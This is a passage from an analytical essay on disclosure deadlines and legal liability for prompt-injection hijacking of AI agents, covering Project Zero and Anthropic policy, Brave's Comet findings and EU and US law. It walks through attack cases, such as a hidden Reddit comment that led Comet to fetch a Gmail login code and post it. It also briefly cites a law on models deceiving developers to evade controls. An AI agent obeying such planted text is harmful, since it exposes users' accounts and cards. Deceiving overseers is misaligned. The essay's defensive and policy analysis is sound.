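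In 2020 Project Zero tried publishing on day 90 even when a patch had come out earlier. It hoped vendors would write patches sooner to give users more time to install them. Willis (2021), who announced the team's next policy, saw no significant change in how fast vendors worked. Under the new "90+30" rule, a vendor that released a patch within 90 days got another 30 days before Project Zero published the technical details. A vendor that missed the deadline got no extra time, and flaws that attackers were already using had a seven-day deadline. Willis expected to shorten both periods gradually, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but 90+30 was still the rule in the autumn of 2026.

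In July 2025 Willis announced a trial in which Project Zero, within about a week of reporting a flaw, would reveal that it had done so. It would name the vendor and the product and give the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The notice was mainly for companies that build on other companies' software, because they often don't learn of a fix until long after it exists. A booking company whose agent runs on someone else's model is in much the same position.

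In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. One of his readers replied that about half the flaws listed were in Google's own products.

Chainguard found the PHP flaw from little more than a hint, which makes it harder to believe Willis's claim that the notice was "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". A notice about a booking agent might reveal even more, because readers would probably start by trying a hostile web page.

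### Whether publication speeds up repairs

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how the threat of publication affects a software vendor. In the model, a public-interest body, such as CERT/CC, decides how long a flaw stays private, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor money, while its customers bear much of the loss from an attack, so the vendor usually releases the patch later than would be best for everyone. The public body can reduce the total harm by shortening the private period.

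In one version of the model, some users can protect themselves without a patch. The best private period is then shorter, because publication helps those users immediately. Users who can't protect themselves may end up worse off. In the hotel case, a booking company that reads a warning can remove its agent's access to card details the same day, but a traveller can't change the agent's settings.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that, at any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. As a hypothetical example, if vendors had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while the flaw was private, half of the patches would be out by day 69. If the flaw were public and the daily chance were 2.5%, half would be out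 by day 28.

The raw data are less clear. Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted how long the flaws covered by the study had stayed unpatched and found that the curves went against the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Both results could be right, because if finders tend to publish the flaws that vendors are neglecting, public flaws will look slow to fix even if publication helps. Arora and colleagues adjusted for some differences between flaws and vendors, but they may have missed others.

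Their data are also from 2001 to 2003, and they measured the effect of publication, not of a deadline still weeks away. The result is good evidence that vendors could often work faster than they chose to, but it doesn't show that a vendor already working as fast as it can will speed up when a finder halves the deadline.

### Anand's case against 90 days

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that the 90-day rule is dead because AI has undermined the assumptions behind it. The Decoder lists four:

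- The finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw.
- Anyone else who finds it will take their time.
- The vendor has a comfortable head start on the patch.
- After the patch comes out, attackers need days or weeks to turn it into a working attack.

His evidence against the first two is the online store flaw that ten people had reported before him. He tested the last one by asking a language model to help him write an attack from newly published security patches for React, a widely used tool for building websites. It took 30 minutes, though the attack could only knock a site offline. He cites Dirty Frag against the third, but if SiCk's account is right, that case is evidence against the last one, as the React case is.

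Anand wants vendors to start repairing critical flaws as soon as a report arrives, and finders to insist on shorter deadlines.

How much a shorter deadline helps depends on how quickly other people find the same flaw. Suppose that in any week there is a 3% chance that someone else finds it, independently of what happened in earlier weeks. The chance that at least one other person finds it within *d* days is 1 − 0.97^(*d*/7). That is about 12% over 30 days and 32% over 90. The results for a much rarer and a much more common discovery look like this:

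| Weekly chance of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 12% | 18% | 32% |
| 30% | 78% | 90% | 99% |

A shorter deadline makes the most difference in the middle row. In the top row the secret is safe for months, and in the bottom row it probably won't last a month. Anand's store flaw was rediscovered even faster, by ten other people in six weeks. If those finders arrived at a steady rate, the chance of a new one each week was about 81%, so even a seven-day deadline is too long for a flaw like that. It is presumably an extreme case, though, and the 3% is only an assumption.

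Rediscovery also doesn't always lead to an attack, because many people who find a flaw will report it. The calculation favors a shorter deadline only if it makes the vendor work faster. If a repair takes 60 days regardless, keeping the flaw private until then carries a 23% risk of rediscovery at the 3% rate. Publishing on day 30 guarantees that attackers can read about the flaw for the remaining 30 days.

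### The deadlines announced in November 2026

Two of the largest finders of software flaws accepted much of Anand's argument within four days of each other. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would replace its 90+30 policy. She writes that AI has made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

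On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the deadlines for flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. Anthropic's stated reason, also given in Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), is that AI makes rediscovery more likely.

| Finder | Deadline in 2026 | New deadline |
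|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | No change |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 days from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest |

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timeline for disclosing flaws the company finds in others' software. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor hasn't acted diligently.

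Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to keep withholding details of a flaw after it is patched. Project Zero's Silvanovich now assumes that attackers can work out a flaw almost as soon as they see its patch. She calls the extra 30 days "no longer meaningful" and thinks they may harm users by making them believe the flaw is still secret. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45, before publishing full technical details, according to the Chinese news report *AI找漏洞太快* (IT之家, 2026). If a patch is public and AI can read it in half an hour, Silvanovich has the better argument. But when a company repairs an agent on its own servers, outsiders have no patch to read, so withholding the details can still protect other companies with the same weakness.

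Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

These deadlines don't generally apply to outsiders' reports about Anthropic's own products. Someone who hijacks a Claude agent is instead subject to the bug bounty policy, under which Anthropic asks finders to stay silent until it gives written permission. From January, Anthropic will normally give other companies 30 days to fix a serious flaw, but someone who reports one to Anthropic will have no set date for disclosing it. Anthropic could remove this difference by applying its own deadlines to the reports it receives.

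### Maintainers and the flood of reports

The people who receive these reports complain instead about the volume. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, the open-source maintainer who was tempted to give up on embargoes, wrote that his projects' processes were "bursting at the seams". His team handled reports in private for up to 90 days, but now had so many that people were breaking embargoes by accident. Overworked developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. Making reports public on arrival would at least let more volunteers help.

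Some of Stanley's colleagues preferred to keep embargoes. They told him that what people type into an AI service takes about six months to reach a new model, which is longer than any embargo his projects allow. They also doubted that AI makes every flaw easy to find, since a thorough search is slow and expensive.

Greg Dahlman similarly argued in the same mailing-list discussion that a flaw someone found with a small free model on a home computer is much more likely to be found again than one that cost a large company tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Dahlman also warned that dropping embargoes wouldn't reduce maintainers' workload, because every early publication would interrupt their other work and slow repairs.

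His distinction would also be a good basis for deadlines on hijacking flaws. A crude hidden sentence takes no effort to try, so many people will think of it. An attack that only a specially trained model such as GPT-Red could find might stay secret for much longer.

Anthropic runs a public dashboard that tracks the possible flaws Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the models had found 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635. To Anthropic's knowledge, maintainers had patched 629, or about 12% of those reported.

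Maintainers haven't necessarily ignored the other 88%. Some reports were only days old, and 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. Maintainers may also accept that a bug is real but see no reason to fix it. Even so, the figures make it hard to believe that unpaid maintainers could repair everything within 30 days. If a project receives ten valid reports a week and can fix only four, its backlog grows by six a week, whatever the deadline.

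Before sending a project a large batch of reports, Anthropic asks how many it can handle, to try to avoid overwhelming maintainers. This leaves more findings waiting to be reported. The risk of rediscovery begins when someone first finds a flaw, even if the maintainer hasn't heard about it, so months may already have passed when the flaw's 30 days begin.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic is giving maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws that are past the old deadline but not yet public. From 1 January, it will publish those that remain unfixed. If repairs continue at the present rate, Anthropic could publish many serious flaws without patches in early 2027.

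A deadline works on a vendor that could work faster but has chosen not to, like the vendor in the 2008 model. It does little for a volunteer with a thousand reports to read. The companies behind the most popular agents are some of the richest in the world, so they have a much weaker case for extra time than Stanley does. But many of the smaller firms that run agents will struggle to meet the new limit, which is half the 62 days that a report on HackerOne takes to resolve on average.

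### Comet and the fix that didn't hold

A deadline normally stops when the vendor releases a fix. With hijacking, it can be hard to tell when that has happened. The browser company Brave discovered this in 2025 when it examined competitors to the browsing agent it was building, including the AI search company Perplexity's browser, Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes what they found for Brave.

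The hijacking text was in a Reddit comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It then read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment, which let anyone who saw the reply take over the account.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity put a first fix in place two days later, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice of publication. The attack appeared to fail when Brave tested it on 13 August, so Brave published on 20 August, 26 days after the report. Further tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped attacks of this kind, and Brave reported the problem again.

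Brave retested twice before publishing and waited until the flaw appeared to be fixed. Project Zero's 90+30 rule would have kept the details private until 12 September, 30 days after the apparent patch. The extra time might have let Brave discover that the patch was incomplete, but it would also have left Comet's users without a warning for another three weeks while the agent remained open to similar attacks.

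Brave's later waits before publishing varied widely. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib published a second Comet flaw after 20 days and one in the Fellou browser after 62. They withheld a third, in Opera Neon, for a little longer at Opera's request. Willison noticed that the post didn't make clear whether Perplexity or Fellou had mitigated the two published flaws.

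Simple retesting can easily make a repair look more effective than it is. If a hijack fails 20 times in a row after a repair, its true success rate could still be almost 14%, because an attack that works 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row. A finder who wants the same confidence that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result applies only to the wording tested.

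### What counts as a fix

The AI security company Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* accepts remedies that leave the model itself unchanged, such as a filter, a new standing instruction or a change in how the system retrieves data. Mindgard judges a remedy by how well it holds up, and may keep the case open if simply rewording the attack gets past it.

When a company asks for more time, Mindgard also considers that retraining a model is slow and expensive, provided the company protects users in the meantime, for example with a filter. Extensions are generally up to 30 days, and Mindgard can renew them as long as the company shows progress.

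This is sensible, but a developer that is always training its next model can always show progress. An extension would be harder to abuse if the company had to report the attack's success rate before and after each change, for new wordings as well as the original. The policy also gives a 90-day deadline in one place and publication 30 days after the first report in another, so a company could reasonably misunderstand how long it has.

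Other rules written for ordinary software don't transfer well. When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and adds its own assessment of the vendor's answer. Under that rule, Guan could have published as soon as GitHub first replied that the Copilot attack was a known issue. A hijacking text may also be the whole attack, so Project Zero's argument that publishing an unfixed flaw seldom helps attackers much may not apply. Project Zero bases that argument on its own reports, which usually describe only one part of a longer attack.

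### Separate clocks for separate repairs

Setting one deadline is difficult partly because the repairs take very different amounts of time. The hotel can delete a review in minutes, the booking company can probably restrict its agent's access to cards within days, and the model developer may need months to retrain its model. A 90-day deadline would give the booking company far more time than it needs, but the developer couldn't finish retraining in seven days.

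Suppose travellers' agents read the hostile review ten times a day, and 3% of those readings leak a card. If the booking company restricts the agent on day 90, about 27 cards will leak. If it does so on day seven, about two will leak, and the company will have prevented the other 25 leaks without any change to the model.

Finders could therefore set a separate date for each repair, and publish a little more at each one. The following times are rough suggestions, not an existing standard:

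| Repair | Who makes it | Reasonable deadline | What the finder can then publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the text | Content owner or host | Two to seven days | A description of the text, without its address if it is still up |
| Restricting permissions | Deployer | Seven days if attackers are using the text, otherwise 30 | The product's name, the risky permission and how to avoid harm |
| Retraining | Model developer | 90 days, with a filter in the meantime | The method and its measured success rate; the text if it no longer works well |

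The first two deadlines are realistic for an attentive company. Owners of hacked sites often cleaned them up within days of a direct message from Google, and Cline fixed its problem within half an hour after Khan published. But some fixes take much longer, and Microsoft needed about five months to fix EchoLeak.

Separate dates also have drawbacks. The finder has to keep track of three conversations, and some readers of the warning on day seven or day 30 will guess the attack before the developer has retrained the model. The warning is usually still worth giving, because other companies can use it to restrict their own agents. It is less useful for products such as job-screening agents, which may have no permission to remove, so the finder has more reason to wait for the developer in those cases.

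The hostile hotel review is on a live page, so the seven-day deadline seems to apply to the booking company. The company might object that nobody has shown the review ever worked, much as the PHP team distinguished probing from successful attacks. The finder can answer that only the company has the records to check. If the company hasn't replied after a week, the finder can warn the public, without printing the review, that the company's agent may send card details to strangers. The model developer would still have almost three months. If the stranger posts the review on another hotel's page, that hotel gets a few days to remove it, but the booking company doesn't get another week.

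## What the law requires and of whom

When the traveller's card is stolen, the law may require someone to report the attack, repair the agent or compensate her. These duties come from different laws and can fall on different parties. Her bank, for example, may have to refund fraudulent charges even though it had no part in the leak and can't repair the agent.

### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make each loss the responsibility of whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives them a reason to prevent the losses worth preventing.

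Suppose, using invented numbers, that hostile reviews cost each booking company's customers €10,000 a year. Each company can prevent this by restricting its agent's access to cards for €5,000, or the model developer can prevent it everywhere by retraining the model for €2 million. If 100 booking companies use the model, restricting all their agents costs €500,000, so the loss should fall on the companies. If 1,000 use it, the total is €5 million, and the developer becomes the cheapest avoider.

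The answer also depends on how well retraining works. With 1,000 companies, yearly losses are €10 million. If retraining prevents 90% of them, the total cost is €3 million, including the €1 million that attackers still steal. If it prevents only 60%, the total is €6 million, and restricting the agents is again cheaper.

The hotel could delete the review at almost no cost once somebody reported it. Without a report, it would have had to search every guest's comments for hidden text. A report can therefore change who the cheapest avoider is.

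Under the EU's rules on software, a company's obligations depend largely on how it supplies the product and what kind of harm results, not on this test.

### Reporting attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. Because a mitigation is enough to start the 14 days, the manufacturer can't delay its final report until there is a complete fix for prompt injection.

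The same 24-hour and 72-hour limits apply to severe incidents, such as those that could put malicious code into a product. For these incidents, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the authorities may warn users instead. In *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) single out the reporting of exploited vulnerabilities as one of the Act's new mandates.

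Manufacturers report through a single online platform, which was live by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). Each report goes to a national incident response team, to ENISA (the EU's cyber security agency) and to the teams in other countries where the product is available (ENISA, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, 2026). A report on a product available in all 27 member states therefore has 28 recipients. If each had the 1% chance of leaking assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%. A leak would do less harm than in an ordinary embargo, because at least one attacker already knows the flaw. The national team that first receives a report can delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience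 Act* page.

The duty to report a vulnerability begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Aonan Guan's demonstrations against Claude, Gemini and Copilot wouldn't have triggered it, because he was a researcher. The intruder who stole Cline's release credential could have put malicious code into the company's software, so the theft might have counted as a severe incident if it had happened after September and the Act covered Cline.

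In the hotel case, the review alone doesn't prove that any agent obeyed it, but the booking company's records of card details going to a strange address probably would. The 24 hours start when the company becomes aware of the attack, so a company that keeps poor records may never have to report anything.

### Agents sold as online services

The booking agent is probably outside the Act because the traveller uses it through a website. On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on which software the Act covers. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that the Act covers browser extensions and apps installed on a phone. A web application used only through a browser isn't covered unless it supports the functions of another product. The guidance isn't binding, but Lewis Silkin, another law firm, expects national authorities to follow it.

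If the booking company also offered a phone app that sent requests to the same agent, the Act would cover the agent, because it covers processing on a manufacturer's servers that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The company would then have to report a hijack to these authorities, which it would not have to do if all its customers used the website. By the same reasoning, the Act should cover Perplexity's Comet browser and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, because users install both.

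This distinction makes some sense for repairs, since users of installed software may need to update it, but much less for warnings, because a thief can use a stolen card just as easily however the traveller reached the agent.

A separate European Union law, the NIS 2 Directive, requires the cloud companies it covers to report significant incidents. It generally applies to those of medium size or larger, so a travel company with twelve employees would be too small.

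Where the Act applies, the duties fall mainly on the company whose name is on the product. CMS, also a law firm, explains that a business that builds an AI model into its own product and markets it under its own name is the manufacturer, whether it rents the model or downloads it. The programmer in the GitHub case built an agent for personal use and marketed nothing, so had no duty to report under the Act. The Act also exempts free, open-source software that its makers don't supply commercially, although organisations that support such software for commercial use have lighter duties.

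### Whether a hijack needs a bug

Many hijacks work even though every line of code does what its author intended. The European Union defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" seems broad enough to include an agent's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's review.

CMS takes a similar view, giving indirect prompt injection as an example of a vulnerability that typically arises when a company integrates a model into a product. This is one firm's reading, and the article also advertises the firm's compliance checks. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission may issue guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act. That guidance would be a good place to settle the question.

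A company might object that every agent is susceptible to some degree, so this reading would make every agent defective on the day it went on sale. The objection is weak against the reporting duty, which covers only weaknesses that someone has maliciously exploited. It is stronger against the repair duties, which don't depend on an attack.

### Repairs from December 2027

Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They will also need a disclosure policy and a point of contact that users can easily find. Many of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no channel for reporting flaws. Any that still lack one on that date will be breaking the law if they sell covered products in the EU. CMS gives the maximum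 fine as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidance, the Act allows some risk to remain if the manufacturer has addressed it well enough to meet the Act's requirements. If no available measure is enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Applied to hijacking, this closely matches David C's advice about systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. A booking company couldn't defend giving an agent unrestricted access to cards by arguing that nobody knows how to make the model safe, because the company could remove that access.

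A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will also have to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and share any fix it has developed. In the hotel case, if the Act covered the agent, the booking company would have to tell the maker of the browsing tool that the tool passes on hidden text. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manufacturer can skip the report if it can confirm the maker already knows.

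The company might also have to tell the model developer, though this is less certain. A downloaded model that runs inside the product looks like a component, but a model on the developer's own servers may not be one, because the Act excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The component rule doesn't require the booking company to tell the hotel, because the hotel's page isn't part of the product.

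### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain harm that defective products cause, even if nobody was careless. It applies to products first marketed or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 settled that products marketed on that day are included.

Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive needs a national law in each member state, and the deadline for those laws is also 9 December. Germany's new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from that date, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

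The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats online services very differently than the Cyber Resilience Act does. Its preamble counts software, including AI systems, as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. The booking company's website agent could therefore be a product for which the company owes compensation, although the Cyber Resilience Act does not require the company to report attacks on it.

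An agent launched before 9 December stays under the old directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A substantial modification can bring it under the new rules. Letting an agent that only searched for hotels also pay for them would probably qualify, if the change created a risk the company hadn't originally assessed.

Several of the directive's rules would help the victim of a hijack:

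- The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so a victim might be able to claim the full amount from either the model developer or the booking company.
- A company can't reduce what it owes because a third party, such as the stranger who wrote the review, helped cause the damage.
- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its records of what the agent did. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

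A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It can't use that defence if the defect comes from a lack of safety updates that were within its control to supply. If attackers found a new way to hijack an installed agent two years after its release, and the maker could have updated the agent but didn't, it couldn't escape liability by showing that the agent was safe when released.

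Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Prompt injection has been publicly known since 2022, so this defence would rarely work. Showing that the defect was hard to fix would not be enough, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have found it.

### What the traveller can claim

These rules probably won't help the traveller, because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. The preamble treats data leaks separately and excludes privacy harms and financial losses that occur on their own. The traveller might have a claim for the cost of recovering her holiday photographs if the review had made an agent delete them, but she has no claim under the directive for a stolen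 card number.

Texts that make an agent run a damaging command are therefore more likely than attempts to steal data to cause damage that the directive covers. Khodayari and colleagues also found such texts more often. However, a company that lost business files this way couldn't claim under the directive.

For a leak, the more useful EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires a company to tell people without undue delay when a leak of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk, as the leak of a payment card often will. This rule is the most likely to get the traveller warned, and it applies to both websites and installed apps.

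The GDPR also lets people claim compensation from a company that violated the regulation. A leak doesn't by itself prove a violation, but in a 2023 case about hacked Bulgarian tax records, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. The booking company would struggle to prove this if its agent had card details it didn't need while reading strangers' reviews.

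The traveller can often get fraudulent charges back from her bank under payment law, without proving anything about the agent. The loss then falls on a bank or a shop that could have done little to prevent the hijack. Unless one of them recovers the money from the booking company, that company pays nothing, even though it could have prevented the hijack at the lowest cost.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made claims based on a company's fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Supporters of new rules have a point when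 card details are leaked, because the product rules don't cover the loss and proving fault takes evidence that only the company holds.

### Reporting duties in the United States

US federal law imposes no general duty to report or repair a hijacked AI agent, though some narrower rules might apply. For example, a company listed on a US stock exchange generally has to disclose a cybersecurity incident that matters to its investors, but the theft of one traveller's card details would not meet that threshold. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security.

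State data breach laws would do more for the traveller. Every state has one, and they typically require a company to notify people when someone has taken their name along with a card number and its security code. The requirement applies whether the thief used a hijacked agent or a stolen laptop.

The new state laws on advanced AI are aimed at much larger harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the developers of the most powerful models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The law defines four kinds:

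- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviour of a model.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
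- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The leak of one card fits none of these. The agent deceived the traveller, not the model's developer. If each stolen card led to a loss of $500, an attacker would need more than two million cards in a single incident to pass the $1 billion threshold. The law also applies only to model developers, so a booking company that rents a model has nothing to report under it.

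New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report. The version the legislature passed in 2025 concerned risks of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. An ordinary hijack would fall far below either state's thresholds.

### Decisions about AI agents

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. Nobody had hijacked the chatbot, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but a booking company would probably do no better with the same argument.

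Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by AI agents. Those agents attacked other organisations' systems, so the outcome may reveal little about who is responsible when a stranger's text takes over an agent.

### Contracts and terms of service

Contracts often decide which company bears a loss. A model developer's terms typically make the deployer responsible for how it uses the model, and cap what the developer will pay for losses. Suppose a hijack costs the booking company €200,000, and its contract caps the developer's liability at the €20,000 it paid in fees that year. The booking company bears the other €180,000, even if the model was half the cause.

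A cap like this weakens the incentive Calabresi had in mind. The developer has less reason to spend €2 million on retraining, even if it is the cheapest cost avoider, when it will never pay any customer more than €20,000.

Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit what a company owes an injured person. If a hijacked agent deleted someone's photographs, that person could therefore claim against the model developer, whatever the booking company had signed. The companies can still divide the cost between themselves afterwards. A manufacturer that includes a small company's software in a larger product can also agree in advance not to seek repayment from that company.

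Terms of service also shift responsibility to users, as Anthropic's policy does when someone turns on automatic edits in Claude Code. The directive allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. But the European Union counts some misuse as foreseeable, for example when a machine operator loses concentration. A programmer who approves a hostile request after thousands of harmless ones has made much the same mistake. The preamble adds that a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe, so a warning in the documentation may protect a vendor less than it expects.

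Contracts could also improve reporting. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to review their supplier contracts to ensure they receive the vulnerability information they need. A booking company could ask its model developer to pass on, within a few days, any report of a hijack that might affect it, though a small travel firm may lack the bargaining power to get this.

### Legal protection for finders

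A finder who reads the hidden text in the hotel's page takes little legal risk, because the page is public. Testing whether the booking company's agent follows the text's instructions is riskier. If the test makes the agent reveal another customer's data, the finder may have broken a law against unauthorised access to computers, even if they meant well.

In the United States, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. A later administration can change that policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. Since 2023, Belgium has protected researchers by law if they meet certain conditions, which include reporting the flaw promptly and doing no more than they need to prove it. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to accept reports, but it doesn't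 give immunity to the people who send them.

Many finders therefore rely on a company's promise not to take legal action. Such a promise usually covers only research that follows the company's rules, as Anthropic's does, and it can't bind anyone else. This is a particular problem with hijacking, because one test can involve several companies' systems. For example, if a finder posts a trial instruction among a hotel's reviews on a booking site, the booking company may welcome the test while the hotel regards it as vandalism.

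Finders can avoid most of this risk by putting the test instruction on a page they own, using their own account and entering a made-up card number. If the agent sends that number to an address the finder controls, the test has shown the weakness without accessing anyone else's data.
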